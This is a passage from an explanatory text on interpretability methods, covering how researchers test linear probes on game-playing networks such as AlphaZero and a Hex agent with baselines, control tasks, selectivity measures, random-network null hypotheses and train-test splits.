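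Researchers can also compare the finished network with an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, to see which concepts became readable late enough to help explain the later improvement in play. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model, before and after reinforcement learning on a board game. Linear probes on a middle layer classified whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether a move was legal with perfect accuracy both before and after the training, so the training did not create this information.

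All of these comparisons set a floor for a probe's score. Researchers can also estimate a ceiling by training a dedicated model, with as many layers as it needs, to predict the concept directly from the position. Suppose a probe scores 0.70. If the dedicated model scores 0.72, the labels are probably noisy and the probe has recovered nearly everything it could. If the dedicated model scores 0.99, a linear probe can't recover most of the concept. A ceiling would have helped with the Go comments, where it was hard to tell how much of the poor scores was due to the reviewers. The ceiling is only an estimate, because an agent that has played millions of games may have learned things that a model can't learn from 100,000 labelled positions. A probe could therefore, in principle, score above it.

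The table below uses invented accuracies for four yes-or-no concepts, each on a balanced test set. A probe on the finished network scores 0.90 on each concept.

| Concept (all scores invented) | Constant guess | Raw input | Untrained network | Early checkpoint | Finished network | Dedicated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop pair | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Pinned knight | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
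| Queen can be captured | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Mate threat | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The four concepts look equally well encoded only when the baseline is a constant guess. For the bishop pair, a probe on the raw input scores as high as one on the trained network. For the pinned knight, the trained network beats the raw input by 26 points, but a network with random weights gets 24 of those points. Training did make queen captures easier to read from the network, but it had done so by the early checkpoint, so this concept can't explain why the finished network plays better than the early one. Only the mate threat keeps getting easier to read until the end of training, and judging by the dedicated model, a probe could hardly do better.

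### How McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero

The AlphaZero chess study included two of these baselines in its main results. McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive of human games, extracted every position and removed duplicates. For each concept with a range of values, they sampled 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for tuning the probe and 30,000 for the final test. Some yes-or-no concepts are rare, and balancing the positive and negative examples left as few as 50,363 training positions.

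They tested 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation function and 116 that they programmed themselves. Many of the 93 were variants of the same idea, such as king safety for each side in the middlegame and in the endgame. For each concept, they fitted a separate sparse linear probe to the 16,384 activations of each layer, and repeated this for copies of the network saved over a million training steps. The positions and the fitting procedure stayed the same, so any change in a concept's score at a given layer had to come from a change in the network.

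The results for each concept form a surface called a what-when-where plot. One axis is the layer, the other is the training step, and the height is the probe's score. Layer 0 is the raw input and training step 0 is the untrained network, so both baselines appear as edges of the plot. If the network learned a concept through self-play, the score should be low along both edges and rise towards the far corner. Probes for random targets, a further control, scored zero everywhere.

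### What became readable, and when

Many of the plots have this shape, including the best-known one, for Stockfish 8's total score. Early in training, probes could hardly predict the score. Their accuracy began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards $r^2$ exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. It levelled off at about 128,000 steps. For many other concepts, accuracy began to rise at around 32,000 steps. The plots for a second training run matched those for the first.

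In the trained network, the probes' scores for checks and possible queen captures rose over the first several layers. This is partly because each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares, so information about a bishop on the far side of the board needs several layers to reach the queen it attacks. The probes can therefore detect short-range captures in earlier layers than long-range ones. The score for a mate threat, meaning that the opponent could give checkmate if it were their turn, kept rising through the whole network. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead without search.

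In well-trained networks, Stockfish's terms for threats, material and imbalance (which compares the two sides' combinations of pieces) were easiest to read at an early layer and much harder to read later. The network may discard a quantity after using it, which the data-processing inequality allows, or keep it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The results for some other concepts are easy to over-interpret. Probes could read each player's material, counted with the usual piece values, at every layer and every stage of training, including from the input, so this result is not evidence of learning. Probes could predict the *difference* between the two players' material only after training. This is stranger, because the difference is just a weighted sum of the input, with 9 for each of the player's queens, −9 for each of the opponent's, and so on, which a linear probe without a penalty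 could compute exactly from layer 0.

The penalty on the probe's weights is the likely cause. To add up the material exactly, a probe needs a weight for every piece on every square where it can stand, about 600 in all, and the penalty discourages using that many. McGrath and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, that the later layers encode the difference compactly. The penalty also weakens the input baseline for other concepts, because a low score at layer 0 can mean either that no linear function of the input predicts the concept or only that the probe would have needed too many weights. Fitting a second probe to the input without the penalty would distinguish the two cases, and this should be feasible with 7,616 inputs and up to 100,000 positions.

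The probes could not read some other concepts at any point. The number of a player's pawns that stand on the same colour as their only bishop scored low even at its peak, and a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. A short program can compute all of these from the board, so the information is in the input. Many of the unreadable concepts involve pawns, and the researchers suspect the penalty again, since there are more pawns than any other kind of piece. The bishop concept may also be hard to read because a pawn on a light square counts only if the bishop moves on light squares, while a linear probe has to give that pawn one fixed weight. Linear probes for "black" and "white" in Othello-GPT faced the same obstacle.

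McGrath and colleagues also tried to connect the concepts to AlphaZero's value output. They fitted the formula

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

where $c$ lists the concept values for a position and $w$ holds one weight for each concept. When they used only the differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the values that players commonly give the pieces after about 128,000 training steps. When they used Stockfish's terms, material received weight early, while king safety, mobility and threats gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. The formula never uses the network's activations. It relates the network's evaluations to facts about the board, and since extra material helps to win games, any competent evaluation would show a similar pattern.

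Games between checkpoints give some independent support for the timing. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's co-authors, reviewed them before he saw the other results. The network from step 32,000 had beaten the one from step 16,000 in all 100 games, and he attributed this to the earlier network's crude evaluation of material. He thought king safety made the main difference in the next pairing, between the networks from steps 32,000 and 64,000.

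### The limits that the authors state

McGrath and colleagues say that no value of $r^2$ between 0 and 1 marks when a concept is present. They consider a sharp jump in $r^2$ between consecutive layers or checkpoints more convincing than a high score alone, though they call this an intuition. Such a jump is at least hard to attribute to the input, which is the same before and after it.

They also warn that their probes can miss information that is clearly present. For example, a grid of 64 activations might light up at the square of any queen that can be captured. The penalty may leave the probe with weights only for the squares where queens are captured most often. The probe would then miss the other captures and score below 1, even though the activations mark all of them. So the scores probably understate what the network encodes in some cases, while confounders (properties that accompany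 the concept, such as a full board with the bishop pair) may inflate them in others. The baselines help with a confounder only if it is already readable from the input or the untrained network. If training made the confounder readable but not the concept, the plot would look just as strong.

Of the five comparisons, the study omits one and has little data for another. It has no dedicated model, so it is unclear how close an $r^2$ of 0.75 is to the best achievable score for Stockfish's evaluation. It also has only one untrained network per training run, so it doesn't show how much the score would vary between sets of random weights.

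### The untrained network as a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to deal with that variation. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

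Random neural networks are the salmon's counterpart, since any mechanism that a method "finds" in them cannot be a product of training. The paper's proposal is to treat them as a null hypothesis. A researcher computes the probe's score $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained network, creates $B$ copies with new random weights, and fits a new probe to each copy to get scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

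$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where the numerator counts the random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. If 3 of 100 do, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both parts keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen threshold for any number of copies. With few copies the test is just less sensitive, because $\hat{p}$ can't fall below $1/(B+1)$.

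The paper applies the test to three probing tasks on language models, with 100 randomised networks for each. In the first, probes on a model called BERT predicted whether a film review was positive. Every layer clearly beat random guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. In the second, probes predicted each word's part of speech, and only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is available from the words themselves and survives passing through random layers. The relevant measure is therefore how much the trained network adds.

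The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random networks kept the trained model's input layer, which represents each word as a list of numbers, and randomised only the layers above it. A probe on the input layer reached an $r^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. An untrained network can therefore be a weaker baseline than the raw input, so it is worth running both. By the last layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, but the input layer alone accounted for most of its score, so a tiny p-value does not imply that the network contributed much.

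### Applying the test to game agents

For a chess network, the test would take fairly little compute, because the random copies need no training. They only have to process the positions once before the researcher fits the probes. One untrained network, as in each of the AlphaZero runs, can't give a p-value below 1/2, but 19 are enough to reach 0.05. For Stockfish's total score, the gap between the trained and untrained networks is so wide that the extra copies would probably change nothing, but they would matter more for concepts with small gaps.

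The salmon study's original problem, running many tests, also applies to probing. With 209 concepts and 20 layers, there are 4,180 combinations for the finished network alone. If training had added nothing, about 209 of them would still pass at the 0.05 level. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, but that would require more than 80,000 random networks. A more practical method is to compare the trained network's best layer for each concept with the best layer of each random network, which leaves one test per concept.

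The baseline is itself an estimate, and its error can be large. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to look for signs that language models had seen test questions during training, and subtracted a baseline from the probes' scores at each layer. The baseline varied across layers by up to 29.1 percentage points in one comparison. When he recomputed it with different random splits of the data, it varied more than the null distribution he was testing against. One result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when he allowed for the baseline's uncertainty. The setting is far from chess, but subtracting an untrained network's score from a trained one's has the same weakness if the researcher computes each score only once.

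The meaning of a small p-value depends on the null hypothesis. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* also tests its probes by shuffling the labels 999 times. The probe for the stage of the game scored an AUC above 0.99, no shuffle exceeded 0.61, and the p-value was 0.001, the lowest possible. Yet the same property was perfectly readable before reinforcement learning began. The shuffles rule out the possibility that the probe could fit arbitrary labels this well, but they don't test whether the training mattered.

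*The Dead Salmons* lists other nulls that researchers could use for game agents. Randomising the weights of a single block of layers, while leaving everything before it intact, would show whether that block makes mate threats easier to read. Researchers could also rotate the activations at random, which mixes the units together without losing information. An ordinary linear probe scores the same after a rotation, because its weights can rotate too. A sparse probe generally scores worse, because a concept that depended on a few units now depends on nearly all of them. McGrath and colleagues found that their probes needed surprisingly few activations, and took this as a sign that parts of the network specialise in particular functions. If they are right, rotating AlphaZero's activations should make their probes much worse.

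*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a randomised network a low bar. Pálsson and Björnsson found that an untrained baseline did not help in their study of Stockfish. Even when a concept passes this test, the network may encode it without using it.

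## Would the same method have found a meaningless concept?

Besides comparing trained and untrained networks on the same concept, researchers can probe the trained network for a concept that means nothing in the game. If a probe scores about as well on the meaningless concept as on the bishop pair, its score on the bishop pair is not evidence that the network learned anything about bishops. But the choice of meaningless concept matters, because a probe will fail on some kinds whatever the network contains.

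### Random targets

McGrath and colleagues gave each position a random number from a standard normal distribution, then fitted probes to predict that number from AlphaZero's activations. They wanted to check that their results depended on the specific concepts and that a probe couldn't separate arbitrary points just as well.

The concern is reasonable because AlphaZero's layers are so wide. With one activation, a linear probe is a straight line, which can pass through any two points. With two activations, it is a plane, which can pass through any three. With 16,384 activations and a constant, the probe has 16,385 adjustable numbers, so it can reproduce any labels on up to 16,385 positions, as long as no position's activations are an exact weighted average of the others' (negative weights included).

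With 100,000 training positions the probe can't match every random number, but it still fits some of the noise. For $p$ activations and $N$ positions, a linear fit without a penalty scores on average about

$$r^2_{\text{training}} \approx \frac{p}{N-1} = \frac{16{,}384}{99{,}999} \approx 0.16$$

on the positions it was fitted to, and about

$$r^2_{\text{new}} \approx -\frac{p}{N-p-2} = -\frac{16{,}384}{83{,}614} \approx -0.20$$

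on new ones. The second number is negative because the fitted weights make the predictions vary in ways that have nothing to do with the new targets, so a constant guess would do better. With 50,363 positions, the study's smallest training set, the same formulas give 0.33 and −0.48. The real effect would be smaller if many of the 16,384 units are always inactive or duplicate each other.

McGrath and colleagues' penalty should bring the score for random targets up from −0.20 to about zero. When no activation helps predict the target, the penalty pushes all the weights towards zero, and the probe predicts about the same value for every position. A score near zero would suggest that the penalty works and that no error in the procedure lets the probes see the test targets. It would do little to explain why the probe for Stockfish's total score exceeded 0.75. Overfitting raises a probe's score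 on its training positions and lowers it on new ones, so it was already a poor explanation for a high score on held-out positions.

### Shuffled labels

Random numbers don't look much like the labels for a yes-or-no concept. Randomly shuffling the real labels among the positions imitates them more closely and keeps the number of positions with the concept the same.

On a balanced test set, a probe for such labels is expected to be right 50% of the time, because the label of a new position is in effect a coin flip, unpredictable from the board. This holds for both linear and large neural probes, on both trained and random networks. Real concepts and confounders therefore both beat this control very easily.

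A probe can pass a shuffled-label test without having found the intended concept. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) fitted probes to predict whether a video model had already seen the part of a video that answers a question. Across nine tests, probes for shuffled labels had AUCs between 0.484 and 0.578, close to guessing. But when all the negative examples came from before the relevant part of the video, elapsed time alone predicted the real labels with an AUC of 0.950. A probe that had only picked up the time would therefore have beaten the shuffled labels by a wide margin. When the negative examples came from both before and after the relevant part, the AUC for elapsed time fell to 0.527, and the probes still worked on all seven models.

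Shuffling is more useful for catching errors in how researchers select their results. Suppose a researcher has 500 test positions, fits probes to nine layers and reports the best one. A guessing probe's accuracy varies by about 2.2 percentage points by chance, and the best of nine independent guessing probes would average about 53%. Repeating the same selection with shuffled labels would reveal this three-point gain over 50%.

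Researchers can also shuffle labels within groups of similar positions, which makes the control much harder to beat. Suppose a probe for the bishop pair detects only how full the board is. Half of the test positions have full boards, and 90% of those have the bishop pair. The other half have nearly empty boards, and 10% of those have it. The probe is right 90% of the time. Ordinary shuffling lowers its accuracy to 50%, so the probe appears to have found the concept. If researchers shuffle labels only among equally full boards, each group keeps its share of "yes" labels, so the probe scores 90% on the shuffled labels too and no longer beats the control.

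*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to language models that reason in writing before they answer. Its probes predict which internal states from that reasoning would lead the model to the right answer if copied into a run without written reasoning. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting where a state came from. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels only among states from the same place. All 50 probes at the study's main layers outperform this control, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

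### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a control that a probe can learn. The paper uses ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. Probes use these numbers to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags the word has. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed. If "dog" gets the adverb tag, every "dog" in the training and test sentences is labeled an adverb.

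The tags mean nothing, but a probe that can tell which word it is looking at can memorise them, and most words in the test sentences also occur in training. The control thus measures how far a probe could get by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with small one-hidden-layer neural networks, using trained layers of ELMo and an untrained version. All numbers below are percentages or percentage points.

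| Probe | Activations | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural, 10 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Accuracy on the real task hardly distinguishes these five cases. The large neural probe could have reached almost the same accuracy on arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Probes on layer 2 were only 0.3 points more accurate than probes on the untrained layer. But words are easier to identify from the untrained layer, which suggests that its probes depend more on memorised words, while probes on layer 2 have to use something that ELMo learned.

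The idea has to be adapted for chess because whole positions rarely repeat. A random label for each position would be as impossible to learn as a shuffled one, so the label has to depend on something that recurs. For example, a researcher could flip a coin for each of the 64 squares and define the concept as "the player's king stands on a square that came up heads". This concept is meaningless in chess, yet a linear probe on the raw board can predict it perfectly in new positions by giving the king a positive weight on the heads squares and a negative weight on the others. If a probe for king safety scores 85% and this control scores 100%, the king-safety probe may have learned only which squares tend to be safe. Flipping a coin for each game would similarly show whether the probe recognises games from positions a few moves apart.

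*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions what such a comparison measures, objecting that control tasks don't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible model for the task just memorises each word's tag. A probe that memorises well may not be the best at picking up grammar from context.

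High accuracy on a control task can come from the network as well as from the probe. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn a random task, because the network never saw the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gives the language model a learned prompt instead of fitting a separate classifier to the activations. Other tests suggested that this prompt could learn little by itself, but the method reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study. In the chess example, too, the probe does so well on the coin flips because the king's square is in the activations.

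### Random concept sets

The controls so far test whether a concept can be read from a network. TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image classifiers, instead measures how sensitive the network's output is to a concept, so it needs its own control.

To apply it to chess, a researcher would collect positions with the bishop pair and a set of random positions, and fit a linear classifier that separates their activations at one layer. The direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest is the concept activation vector $u$. For each test position with activations $z$, the researcher then calculates how a small step in that direction would change the network's value $v$:

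$$S(z) = \nabla v(z) \cdot u$$

The TCAV score is the share of positions for which $S$ is positive. A score of 90% seems to mean that the bishop pair nearly always raises the network's evaluation.

But such a direction exists for any two small sets of positions. If each set has 50 positions, the classifier has to separate only 100 points, each with 16,384 activations, which it can do perfectly even if both sets are random. A meaningless direction can also get an extreme score. If the value depended on the activations in the same linear way everywhere, $S$ would be the same for every position, and any direction would score either 0% or 100%. TCAV's control therefore replaces the concept's examples with more random positions, repeats the procedure many times, and compares the real concept's scores with the range of scores from these random runs.

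Random sets can expose a method that gives strong results for arbitrary directions, but like ordinary shuffling, they don't control for other properties that tend to accompany the concept. Positions with the bishop pair have fuller boards than random positions, so the concept may score higher than the control only because fullness affects the value. Random sets with equally full boards would be a fairer comparison. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) use two other controls when they change a language model's activations along a concept's direction. One is a random direction, and the other is the direction from a probe fitted to shuffled labels. Both control changes are the same size as the real one and are made in the same layer.

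### The Hex study

Lovering and colleagues combined matched examples, a structured control and tests of play in their study of Hex. They used an agent that Andy Jones had trained in the style of AlphaZero on a 9×9 board. Its network has eight layers of 512 units, and it searches with 64 simulations per move. They report that it won 92% of its games as Black against the strong Hex program MoHex. Black moves first and would win every game with perfect play.

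They chose nine concepts from guides for human players, each of which is a pattern of pieces and empty cells:

- Four patterns connect pieces in the middle of the board. In the simplest, the bridge, two pieces of one colour share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player fills the other and the pieces connect. The other three are the crescent, the trapezoid and the span.
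- Edge patterns guarantee that a piece can connect to the side of the board.
- Two patterns concern ladders, in which an attacker runs along an edge while the defender blocks each move. A bottleneck lets the defender hold out, and an escape lets the attacker break through.
- Dead cells can't affect the result, whoever fills them. Captured cells effectively belong to one player already, because that player can answer a move in one of them by making it dead. Nobody gains anything by playing in either kind.

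For each concept, the researchers generated about 2,500 boards by placing the pattern somewhere on an empty board and adding random enemy pieces. The boards without the concept had the same piece statistics, but the pattern's pieces stood in random places, so a probe that only counted pieces could do no better than guess. The researchers also made two versions of each concept. In the short-term version, the pattern connects to the player's edges, so using it wins the game. In the long-term version, the pattern doesn't connect to the edges, so the player needs more moves to win.

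The control scrambles the boards but keeps their labels. The researchers moved the pieces on each cell to a randomly chosen new cell, using the same mapping for every board. For instance, all pieces on c4 might go to h7 and all pieces on d4 to a2. The scrambled boards contain the same information, since the moves can be undone, but the pieces in a bridge no longer form its usual pattern. The researchers ran the scrambled boards through the trained network and fitted new probes to predict the original labels. Selectivity is the original probes' accuracy on the real boards minus the new probes' accuracy on the scrambled ones.

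This control is stricter than shuffled labels because a probe can learn it. A linear probe on the raw board should score the same on both versions, apart from small differences in fitting, because its weights can be rearranged to match the cells. An untrained copy of this network should also show no difference on average, because its first layer connects every cell to every unit with random weights and so has no built-in information about which cells are neighbours. High selectivity therefore has to come from training. This argument would fail for a convolutional network like AlphaZero's, because its design already specifies which squares are adjacent.

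*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent controls. The Hex control is still not equivalent to a shuffle, because Lovering and colleagues used one fixed rearrangement for all boards, which kept the labels predictable.

Selectivity was high for the short-term concepts and slightly lower for the long-term ones. The exceptions were the two ladder concepts, which probes detected easily but with low selectivity, so the probes must have detected them on the scrambled boards too. Lovering and colleagues suggest that ladders are easier to memorise because they run along the edges and so can appear in fewer arrangements. Someone who looked only at accuracy could have concluded that the network had learned the ladders best.

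The probes were most accurate in the middle layers for long-term concepts and in the last layers for short-term ones. Networks with two and four layers showed the same pattern. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may appear later because they need information from the whole board, which takes more layers to combine, or because they directly determine the next move. However, this comparison of layers uses accuracy rather than selectivity, and the two measures ranked ELMo's layers in opposite orders in Hewitt and Liang's experiment.

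The scrambled boards are unlike anything in the network's training, so it may process them badly for reasons unrelated to bridges. Lovering and colleagues found that the network's first layer had learned which cells are neighbours. The weights for neighbouring cells grew more alike during training, and by the 15th of 20 checkpoints they reproduced the layout of the board almost exactly. Such a network might represent any compact group of pieces better than a scattered one. A researcher could test whether it represents bridges in particular by using a control pattern that is as compact as a bridge but has no value in Hex.

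### What the Hex agent did with the concepts

Lovering and colleagues also tested the agent's play on 100 boards per concept. For patterns that help a player connect, they extended both sides' chains so that the agent had to use the pattern or lose. On a bridge board, for example, the opponent fills one of the bridge's two empty cells, and the agent loses unless it fills the other. For dead and captured cells, the agent played on against itself and passed the test if it never filled them.

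The agent began to improve on these tests about halfway through training, and by the end it could win with all the connecting patterns. The search chose the right moves earlier in training than the policy did on its own. Scores on the tests of play also rose 5% above their starting value before the probes' scores did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds the concepts first and that the network learns them by imitating the search. This fits how AlphaZero learns, but a search can also find the only saving move by trying the alternatives, without any concept of a bridge.

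The tests of the connecting patterns have a further problem, which the researchers acknowledge. Each test requires the agent to stop an opponent who is about to win, so the agent could pass them all by following that one rule. Pass rates differed somewhat between concepts, which suggests that the patterns matter too.

Dead and captured cells come closest to concepts that the network encodes but the agent doesn't act on. Probes detected them less well than the other concepts, and at the end of training the agent still wasted moves on such cells in 25% of the tests. These wasted moves may reflect how the agent was trained rather than ignorance of the concepts. It gets the same reward for a slow win as for a quick one, so wasting a move doesn't reduce its reward when the game is already won. In one position where Black had three bridges and a certain win, nearly all moves had values above 0.98,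 and the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Even with the connecting patterns, it passed the tests less often when it could take longer and still win.

An agent may fail a behavioural test because it lacks the concept or because the concept makes no difference to the result. On the forced boards, a mistake with a bridge loses the game, which removes this ambiguity. A board can do the same for a dead cell only if wasting one move loses the game, and a researcher could build such positions. Lovering and colleagues didn't test whether the agent misplayed the same boards on which the probes failed. Their results therefore show that the network encodes most of the concepts and that the agent can play in line with them, but not that its play depends on what the probes found.

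### How powerful should a probe be?

Selectivity is lowest for powerful probes. A large enough neural probe, trained on enough examples, could compute mate threats itself from any layer that preserves the position, so its success would not show whether the network had computed them. McGrath and colleagues chose sparse linear probes for this reason.

A simple probe carries the opposite risk of missing information that the network does contain. Linear probes for "black" and "white" failed on Othello-GPT although its activations encoded the board, and a sparse probe can miss queen captures that a network represents square by square. Hewitt and Liang met the same problem in a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on. With default settings, their nearest equivalent of a linear probe reached 89.0% accuracy and a neural probe reached 92.3%. But the neural probe scored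 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. When they retuned the probes for selectivity, a neural probe remained the most accurate, so they concluded that some of the information was not available to the simpler probe.

A more powerful probe can also introduce new errors. Hewitt and Liang examined the errors of ten linear and ten neural probes for parts of speech. The neural probes were better at distinguishing nouns from adjectives, but they often mislabelled names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes combined two signals, one for names and one for the final "s", into a category that ELMo did not represent.

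How powerful the probe should be depends on the claim. If the claim is that a layer contains enough information to recover the concept, the most powerful probe gives the best estimate, because a weaker one may miss information that is there. In chess this claim is usually trivial, because the input already contains the information. If the claim is that the network has partly computed the concept, the probe has to be too weak to do that computation itself. Restricting the probe to be linear is convenient but not necessarily right, because the network's next layer is non-linear and can use information that a linear probe can't read.

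The raw-input baseline helps here because it works for a probe of any size. If a neural probe detects mate threats with 95% accuracy from layer 10 but only 70% from the board, the network has made them much easier to detect, even if the probe is powerful. Pálsson and Björnsson fitted both linear and neural probes to Stockfish's network, one of the few such comparisons on a chess engine.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose to measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Their measure is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. For a balanced set of 100,000 positions, each label takes one bit without a probe. But the receiver can fit a probe to the labels received so far and use it to predict the next ones, and a label to which the probe gave probability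 $q$ then takes only $-\log_2 q$ bits. If a probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 after 1,000 examples, the remaining 99,000 labels take 0.15 bits each and the total is about 16,000 bits. If a probe for another concept needs 50,000 examples to reach the same accuracy, the total is about 58,000 bits. The higher total shows that the second concept is much harder to extract, even though both probes end up equally accurate.

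A powerful probe gains nothing on random labels by this measure, since memorising old labels doesn't help to predict new ones. Voita and Titov report that their measure also doesn't need the careful tuning that selectivity does. McGrath and colleagues list it among the methods that might improve on their sparse probes. The measure would not remove confounders such as the fullness of the board, because they are easy to extract too.

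### What a good control leaves unproved

A control excludes only the alternatives that it imitates, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the network really encodes the property. Random tags imitate memorised words, and shuffling among equally full boards imitates a probe that detects fullness. Neither would expose a probe for the bishop pair that responds to open diagonals. A researcher has to think of that alternative and build a control for it, for example by comparing positions with equally open diagonals.

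Low selectivity doesn't show that a concept is absent either. A network could represent king safety perfectly and also record the king's square. A probe would then score 100% on king safety and 100% on the coin flips, so its selectivity would be zero.

No control of this kind can show that the network uses the concept, either. If someone replaced the weights in AlphaZero's policy head with random ones, the network would choose its moves arbitrarily, but the twenty layers below would compute the same activations. Every probe would keep its accuracy and selectivity, and the bishop pair would pass the same controls.

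## Does the explanation hold on positions it was not built from?

Researchers score probes on held-out positions so that a probe can't do well by memorising its training set. This works better the more the held-out positions differ from the training positions. An ordinary chess move changes only two of the 64 squares, and most concepts have the same value before and after it. If the position after White's 20th move is in the training set and the position after Black's reply is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the first will probably be right about the second.

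### Splitting by position or by game

The simplest precaution is to remove exact duplicates. Chess software writes each position as a line of text called a FEN string, and researchers can check that no string occurs in both sets. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) guarantees this for its benchmark. But a position one move away from a training position still passes the check. Even the same board can pass, because a FEN string also contains move counters. A board that arises on move 12 in one game and move 14 in another has two different strings unless researchers remove the counters.

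A stricter split assigns each game, with all its positions, to either training or testing. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for tracking the board from a list of moves, separates training from validation games using a number computed from each game's identifier, so a given game is always in the same set.

Splitting the data by game still leaves some overlap between training and validation positions. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how much Stockfish's evaluation would change if a given piece were removed. They split their games 80 to 20, and 6–8% of the validation positions also occurred in the training games because of shared openings.

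An earlier version of Tang and colleagues' code assigned individual pieces to the training and validation sets at random, so the network had usually seen the same board in training with a different piece removed. This leak should have made the validation error look too small. But the error averaged about 1.5 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) higher with the random split than with the split by game, on errors of around 124 centipawns. The leak therefore seems to have done little harm, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two splits may have used different games. Tang and colleagues say the comparison used a small set of Magnus Carlsen's games, yet the figures for the random split are identical to those they report for a different dataset.

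McGrath and colleagues used the weaker method in their AlphaZero study. They removed positions with duplicate FEN strings, then drew training and test positions at random from the rest, so one game could supply both. When they trained AlphaZero itself, they took at most 30 positions per game on average to limit overfitting, so they knew that neighbouring positions resemble each other. They don't raise the issue for their probes, so I infer the risk of leakage from their procedure.

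A rough estimate shows how large the leak could be. Suppose their 100,000 games averaged 80 positions each, or 8 million in total. The 100,000 training positions for a typical concept would then be 1.25% of the pool. The chance that the training set contained at least one of the other 79 positions from a test position's game is

$$1-(1-0.0125)^{79}\approx 0.63.$$

The chance that the training set contained one of the four positions nearest to a given test position is about 5%. Most test positions would therefore have had a loosely related position in the training set, but few would have had a nearly identical one. The risk of close matches is greater for rare yes-or-no concepts. The researchers ran short of positive examples for some of these, so they probably used a large share of the ones they had, and a rare pawn structure can stay on the board for 20 moves.

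The study's random targets could not have revealed such a leak, because knowing the number for one position did not help predict the number for its neighbour. The control based on one coin flip per game would be a better check.

Researchers can also rescore an existing model using only test data from games that supplied no training data. *Matilda* (2026), which combines engine search with a model of human play, reports such a check. In some games, one player's moves had gone into training and the other's into evaluation, so the researchers excluded every evaluation move from a game that had supplied training data. The gain they claim for players rated 3000 or higher was still 24.0%, with an interval from 17.8 to 30.8, statistically indistinguishable from the gain on all the data. For AlphaZero, by the estimate above, about 11,000 of the 30,000 test positions came from games without any training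 positions. Scoring the finished probes on those would show whether they do as well on games they were not trained on.

Leakage probably wouldn't overturn the main AlphaZero results. McGrath and colleagues used the same positions for every layer and checkpoint, so leakage can't easily explain why a concept became more readable during training. But it could inflate the scores themselves, such as the $r^2$ of 0.75 for Stockfish's evaluation.

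New games can also be less varied than they seem. Cao and colleagues drew their Othello games from an alphabetically sorted file of 990,623 games, and the standard loading procedure shuffles only 10,000 at a time. All their experiments therefore used games from the first percent or two of the file. Changing the random seed replaced about 80% of the games, but the replacements came from the same part of the file, so Cao and colleagues don't count a rerun with a new seed as a replication.

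### New positions and new kinds of positions

Testing a probe on held-out games of the same kind shows whether it has memorised its training examples. But a probe meant to detect the bishop pair could pass this test even if it detects full boards instead. It would fail on endgames where a player has two bishops and little else. These endgames are an example of a changed distribution, in which the test positions come from a different source or follow different patterns from the training positions.

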